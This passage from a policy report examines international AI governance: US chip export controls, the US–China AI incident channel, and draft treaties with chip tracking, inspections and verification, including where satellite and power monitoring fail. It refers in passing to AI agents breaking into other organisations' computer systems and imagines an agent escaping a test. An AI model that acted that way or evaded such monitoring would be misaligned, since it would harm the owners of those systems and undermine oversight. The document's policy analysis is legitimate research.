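The United States can also act before anyone has trained a model, by controlling who gets the chips. A company that wants to export an AI chip goes through roughly these steps:

1. It compares the chip with technical limits. The main one multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A score of 4,800 or more means the exporter needs a licence for China and some other countries.
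2. It checks where the buyer is and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters, since a Chinese firm could otherwise order through a foreign branch.
3. If it needs a licence, it applies to the Commerce Department, which can refuse or set conditions.

Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800 for "total processing performance", a measure used in US export controls. People who deliberately violate these controls can go to prison for up to 20 years.

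These rules also cover many chips made abroad with American software or equipment, and almost every advanced chip depends on one or the other. Buyers who are cut off have few alternatives, because Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

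The United States needs its allies' cooperation to use this leverage fully. According to Sada El-Balad, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said after meeting his Chinese counterpart that export controls were for the Netherlands to decide, and he opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China.

Smugglers have evaded the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips reached China illegally in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, more than the 100,000 chips in Elon Musk's xAI data centre in Memphis when it opened that year. Smuggled chips are less useful if they are scattered among many buyers, but the number is still substantial. Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries.

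On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department acted against such rentals. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped them in May. The Trump administration also blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200. In the week of the November 2026 restrictions, he told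 Fox News that the United States might sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years. From this record, a Chinese official could reasonably expect many of the restrictions to change, which weakens them as a deterrent.

China may also be losing interest in American chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but Chinese companies had ordered few because the country was building its own supply. He also thought China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both claims could be true if Beijing is pushing companies to accept weaker domestic chips while its industry catches up. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) had already noted in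 May that Beijing seemed in less of a hurry to get the controls lifted. The controls may therefore slow Chinese developers while giving China a stronger reason to build a chip supply that they can't restrict.

Chip export controls have a more basic problem as a way to enforce AI safety, because Washington decides who may buy chips mostly by nationality and destination. A careful data centre operator in Malaysia may need a licence, while OpenAI could keep buying chips at home after its agents had broken into other people's systems. The United States could make safe conduct a condition of buying chips, but it would then have to apply that condition to American companies too.

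### The arrangement between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice premier, in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The negotiators left chip controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

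Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in Washington that week. Afterwards the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese government's otherwise similar statement calls the technology AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

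Neither government announced what would trigger a notification. The American fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). The announcements are political commitments, with no sign of a treaty behind them or a penalty for failing to notify the other side.

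Some people involved on the Chinese side want more than this. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the talks and described in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* what the next round could cover. The two countries would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and how to respond if one side failed to report. Attaching a consequence to a failure to report would make this the beginning of an enforceable rule.

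MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and misuse of AI for weapons, and advise against arms-control-style bargaining. They would leave export controls and policy on open-source models out of the talks. They also want technical experts in both delegations, because a meeting in Geneva in 2024 stalled without the right mix of people. Modest talks are more likely to survive a quarrel over trade or Taiwan. But the governments could define what counts as an incident even without agreeing on penalties. Until they agree on a definition, each can decide that its own embarrassing cases do not qualify.

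Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human should be involved in launching any major military operation. This would cover part of the military use that the EU's AI Act leaves out. However, VOA reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The two sides had scheduled their second AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

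The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is a closer Cold War precedent for a US–China channel than the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea went further by setting rules for how ships and aircraft should behave and providing for regular reviews.

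A hotline also depends on both governments being willing to use it. In August 2022 China suspended military contacts with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore them in November 2023 but made little use of them, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials met again on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on crisis communication. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computer systems during another dispute over Taiwan, one government might refuse to talk just when the AI channel was most needed.

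The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped from a test, quickly telling Chinese officials might persuade them that it was not espionage, especially if the message included technical records. The channel would be much less useful for openly shared models, because the original developer may not know who is running a copy or what it has done. Bessent thinks China has only recently realised how powerful its own open-source models are, according to The News' *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*.

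| Measure | Whom it reaches | What a breach can cost | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that put models on the European market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or withdrawal of the model | Most purely internal use, military use, copies of open models, companies that stay out of Europe |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Intrusions that injure nobody, smaller models, notice to foreign victims |
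| China's generative AI rules | Companies offering AI to the public in China | Suspension or blocking of the service | Internal and military use, services offered only abroad |
| US chip controls | Exporters and foreign buyers of advanced chips | Loss of supply, fines or prison | Smuggled or Chinese-made chips, models already trained, unsafe conduct by American firms |
| US–China channel | The two governments | Nothing announced | Every other country, and any incident neither side chooses to report |

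### National advantage and consent

Many governments object that powerful countries write such rules to suit themselves. Sada El-Balad reported that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned at the Security Council's November debate against stretching the idea of national security too far and putting up technological barriers. The new chip restrictions support his complaint, because an American company building a data centre in Malaysia gets an exemption that a Malaysian company does not. Neither Malaysia nor Brazil had a vote on the restrictions. China has its own interest in the argument, and its rules also let it shut foreign AI services out of its market.

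The usual reply is that these are the only AI rules with working penalties. The European Commission and a Californian court can fine OpenAI, which no UN body can do, and an American official can stop a shipment of chips. If a government waits for every country to consent, the rule may end up too weak to matter. The reply is strongest for the European and Californian laws, because elected legislatures passed them and the companies they govern chose to sell or work in those places. It is weaker for the chip controls, which restrict foreign buyers mainly to protect an American lead.

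Effective penalties also help only the people whom a law protects. When a reporter asked whether talks with Washington would be enough, China's foreign ministry said it wants the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Countries outside the US–China talks have good reason to agree. Australia is an American ally with a large market for AI, yet no EU, Californian or Chinese law clearly required OpenAI to warn it. California could narrow this gap by adding unauthorised access to other people's computers to its list of reportable incidents and requiring developers to notify the owners, including foreign governments. It already requires companies to tell Californians when hackers steal their personal data. The change would not need a Security Council vote, though a court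 might have to decide whether a state can extend such a duty to victims abroad.

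## Draft agreements that would make AI rules verifiable

No law clearly required OpenAI to warn Australia, and no treaty would have let anyone check the company's account of what happened. Several researchers have drafted international agreements that would let outsiders check what AI developers do. No government has adopted any of them, so they are untested, but they describe in detail what enforcement would require, including how many chips a company could own before it had to tell inspectors.

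### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The agreement would stop companies and governments from developing more capable general AI, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing systems.

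Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of operations a developer may use:

- Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations is forbidden.
- So is using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
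- Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations.

These limits are very strict. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the proposed maximum.

Under the draft, any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and still use them for permitted work.

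The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. The draft assumes that an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, so

training time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × 10^15).

Sixteen chips would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore train a modest model but would find it impractical to break the ban.

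A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any decision, and either could veto the technical body's actions.

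### From a concern to a penalty

Article XI of the draft sets out what happens when one government suspects another of cheating:

1. The government notifies the suspected country, the director-general and the Executive Council. The suspected country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is not good enough, the complaining government can ask the Executive Council for help, including a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's order.
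3. The Executive Council decides whether the country has violated the agreement.
4. If it has, the Executive Council can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

According to the commentary, the Executive Council could also take its recommendations to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. That would add three vetoes, since France, Russia and the United Kingdom could each block a Security Council resolution that the United States and China both wanted.

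The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, whereas the draft requires both the United States and China to agree. Each country can vote even when its own conduct is in question, so the United States could refuse an Australian request to inspect OpenAI. The procedure might work well against Brazil or France, but most frontier developers are in the two countries that could block an inspection.

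Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because they consider superintelligence very dangerous and because one country's withdrawal might lead others to follow. They admit that such barriers are hard to make work, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the nuclear treaty. A government determined to leave might also refuse to give up this hardware first.

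### Inspections in return for chips

Belfield proposes a less drastic system that would let frontier AI development continue under supervision. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries followed them and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

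The threat of losing chip supplies could stay effective longer than many sanctions because chips go out of date within a few years. A country couldn't easily stockpile chips, expel the inspectors and stay at the frontier. The agreement would also need only a few suppliers to join, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. He answers the charge that this would antagonise China by arguing that existing controls already shut it out, whereas his agreement would offer it a way back in. This argument is weaker now than when he made it in 2024, because the United States has since allowed China to buy some powerful chips without any safety conditions. China therefore has less to gain from accepting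 inspections.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would build the limits into the chips. A chip might stop after a fixed number of operations or need a new licence to keep running, and manufacturers could sell chips in fixed sets that owners could not join into larger clusters. Governments would also keep a global chip register, control exports and limit production. If the hardware worked, regulators could prevent a dangerous training run instead of having to catch and punish the developer afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that neither the technology nor the political will is ready.

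### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to know where chips are before they can check how they are being used. Sales records are a good place to start because so few companies make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after more work. Ownership data also don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for the largest sites.

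Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The table combines the training times in the MIRI draft with what Koopmanschap and Barten say an outsider could notice.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Heavy power use and large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size |
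| 1,000 | 12 days | Little, since hospitals and supermarkets use similar cooling units |
| 100 | 4 months | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

A program tested on satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. These results also depend on nobody trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government tried to, inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

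The MIRI draft's strict limit makes this problem worse, because a cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could break the ban in under two weeks. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set the limit at 10^27 operations, which a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about three years to reach. A limit that high would be far easier to enforce but would allow much more capable models.

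New chips are easier to track than old ones because almost all of them pass through TSMC's factories, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Belfield suggests giving each chip an identity number and recording every sale in a register. The register's operators could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender. The check fails if the owner can copy the chip's secret key and use it to answer from a machine somewhere else.

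### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would begin by watching the gates of a declared data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years, since many sites already have suitable fences and cameras. Watching the gates can show that someone is removing chips, but not what the remaining chips are computing.

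Inspectors could detect AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has done this with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a developer splits a job between providers. No one has published how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

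Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare every job, then rerun parts of some jobs to check that the results match. The declared jobs would have to add up to roughly the amount of work the chips had done. An operator that declared 70 units of work when power meters suggested 100 would have to explain the other 30. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider this promising but say that the methods still have unsolved technical problems.

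Devices attached to network cables could record the data that chips exchange, and technicians could fit some versions to existing equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only an outline of a design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic so that rival governments could check it later.

Counters built into chips could eventually give the most precise record, but Ansari finds that the hardware most needed for treaties is also the least developed. He cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if manufacturers had started in 2026, most chips would not have it until the early 2030s. Scher and colleagues expect development to take two to five more years. They hope technicians could then modify existing chips within one or two years, provided inspectors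 were already tracking them. Until then, they propose stationing inspectors at the sites and switching off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

None of these checks was designed for an incident like the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI's agent was using a trained model to research public spending, which inspectors would probably have classed as permitted work. The MIRI limits might have prevented such a capable agent, but only if they had taken effect before OpenAI trained its model. Network records would have been more useful to Australia, because investigators could have compared them with OpenAI's logs to see whether anything was missing.

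### Informants and intelligence

Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues recommend depend on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These need little new technology and could begin almost immediately. They could also expose violations that instruments miss, such as a secret research project that uses few chips.

The MIRI draft would cancel non-disclosure agreements that prevent people from reporting violations and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more people, and the Soviet Union still hid its size until a defector revealed it. Whistleblowing works only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to risk reporting it,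 and a government can choose loyal staff for a secret project.

Intelligence agencies can investigate without a country's permission, but they rarely want to reveal how they know something, so other governments have to take their word for it. After American and British intelligence about Iraq's weapons proved wrong in 2003, many governments would hesitate to support sanctions on that basis, let alone an attack.

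### Cheaper training and scattered chips

Even a good inspection system would weaken as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes C operations to train today, an equally capable one will take

C ÷ 3^t

after t years. A model that needs 10^24 operations now would need only 10^22 after a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. The same trend would shrink the clusters that inspectors had to find, from 10,000 chips to 1,000 in about two years.

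The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of training models across distant sites. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary, since research could still make AI more capable if the agreement limited only computation. The research restrictions would be the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a small team can test an idea on ordinary equipment.

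A developer could also spread its chips out. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would have about as much capacity as a 1,000-chip cluster, although slow connections between them would delay the training. The draft would count the sites as one cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would first have to detect the link between them. Baker and colleagues also want verification to cover large scattered collections of chips, but they deal only with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their proposals would not cover smaller networks.

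The draft also concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgment needs revisiting. Anthropic's Kaplan now wants companies to track how much AI accelerates AI research. If the effect is large, inspectors would also have to monitor what trained models are doing, which Scher and colleagues warn would be much harder.

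### When the violator is powerful

All these methods only produce evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what governments should do with it. Whatever response governments choose, the threat must outweigh the gain from cheating, as in the repeated game between two rivals. This is hardest when the United States or China is cheating.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence or lose control of it. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect the saboteur to disrupt the project covertly at first, then attack it openly with cyber weapons and, if all else failed, bomb its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after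 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the AI superpowers are already in this position.

| Design | What happens to a violator | Would it work against the United States or China? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Sanctions, loss of chips, then sabotage or force | Each could block a finding against itself, so the other would have to act alone |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Suppliers stop selling it advanced chips | The United States is a main supplier, and China is building its own supply |
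| Limits built into chips | Its chips stop working | Only if it had let others control the licences |
| MAIM | Rivals sabotage its projects | Possibly, at the risk of war |

MAIM needs no vote, so nobody can veto it. For it to work, however, a government would have to know that a rival's project was close to success, and the rival would have to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that governments announce their escalation steps, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. The MIRI draft does not require remote sites, partly on the grounds that a data centre could usually be disabled without much harm to people nearby.

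*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security could make this kind of deterrence more dangerous. If companies protected their projects well against hackers and spies, a rival might be able to threaten only a missile strike. Accidents could be dangerous too. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese AI developer instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government might have mistaken the break-in for the start of a sabotage campaign and retaliated.

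Governments also have a safer option that needs no Security Council vote. When one state breaks an obligation to another, international law generally lets the injured state suspend some of its own obligations in return, if the response is proportionate and doesn't involve force. If the United States broke an AI treaty, the Netherlands and Japan could together withhold chipmaking equipment, and the European Union could restrict American AI services. They would also hurt their own companies, and the United States could retaliate, so they would probably do this only over a very serious breach.

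### Force without the Security Council

The MIRI draft treats Protective Actions as a last resort. Except in emergencies, a government should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If it then decided to attack, it would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate for a justified attack or treat it as aggression.

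The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack. Some governments argue that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent. Scher and colleagues go further and would allow force to stop a project whose result might be dangerous, even if its developers intend no harm. Israel made a similar argument in 1981, when it said it had bombed Iraq's reactor in self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

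Members of the agreement would at least have consented to the rule in advance. Their consent would not bind countries that had never joined, which the draft also treats as legitimate targets. Even among members, Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties, and most international lawyers think that states cannot waive the ban on aggression by treaty. A government that wanted clear legal authority for a strike would still need authorization from the Security Council, where the target or one of its allies might have a veto.

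Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to state the conditions for an attack openly and make the threat credible. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards and could punish one that was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the United States or China could veto a finding against its own attack. The draft might therefore restrain smaller members while giving the two largest a justification for using force.

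### Objections and replies

Companies and governments would worry about inspections exposing their secrets. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data for any training run above 10^22 operations. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and military sites could have less intrusive checks. But the technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French company would in effect be sharing its files with the governments of its main competitors. Baker and colleagues would instead use devices that confirm whether a rule has been kept without revealing the underlying data, though many don't exist yet.

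The same arrangements would concentrate power. Two governments could decide which models everyone else may train, and could amend the agreement without any other member's consent. Scher and colleagues say that this reflects who leads in AI, and that other countries could join the Executive Council later. Critics fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Baker and colleagues propose a more practical safeguard, requiring several parties to approve any use of a monitoring device to shut chips down.

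A long halt would also delay useful discoveries. The draft would allow existing models to keep running and make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, but Scher and colleagues accept that the world would still lose some benefits. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies that loss. Belfield's system would sacrifice far fewer benefits, since it would permit frontier training and apply to fewer than 1% of high-end chips. But it would offer less protection if the agency's safety standards turned out to be wrong.

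The most immediate obstacle is that the United States rejects global governance of AI, and China has not offered to open its data centres to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement has no chance at present and suggest reaching it in stages. The two countries would begin with joint declarations and research into verification. They would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about large training runs, and only later accept binding limits. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither has said it intends to go further.
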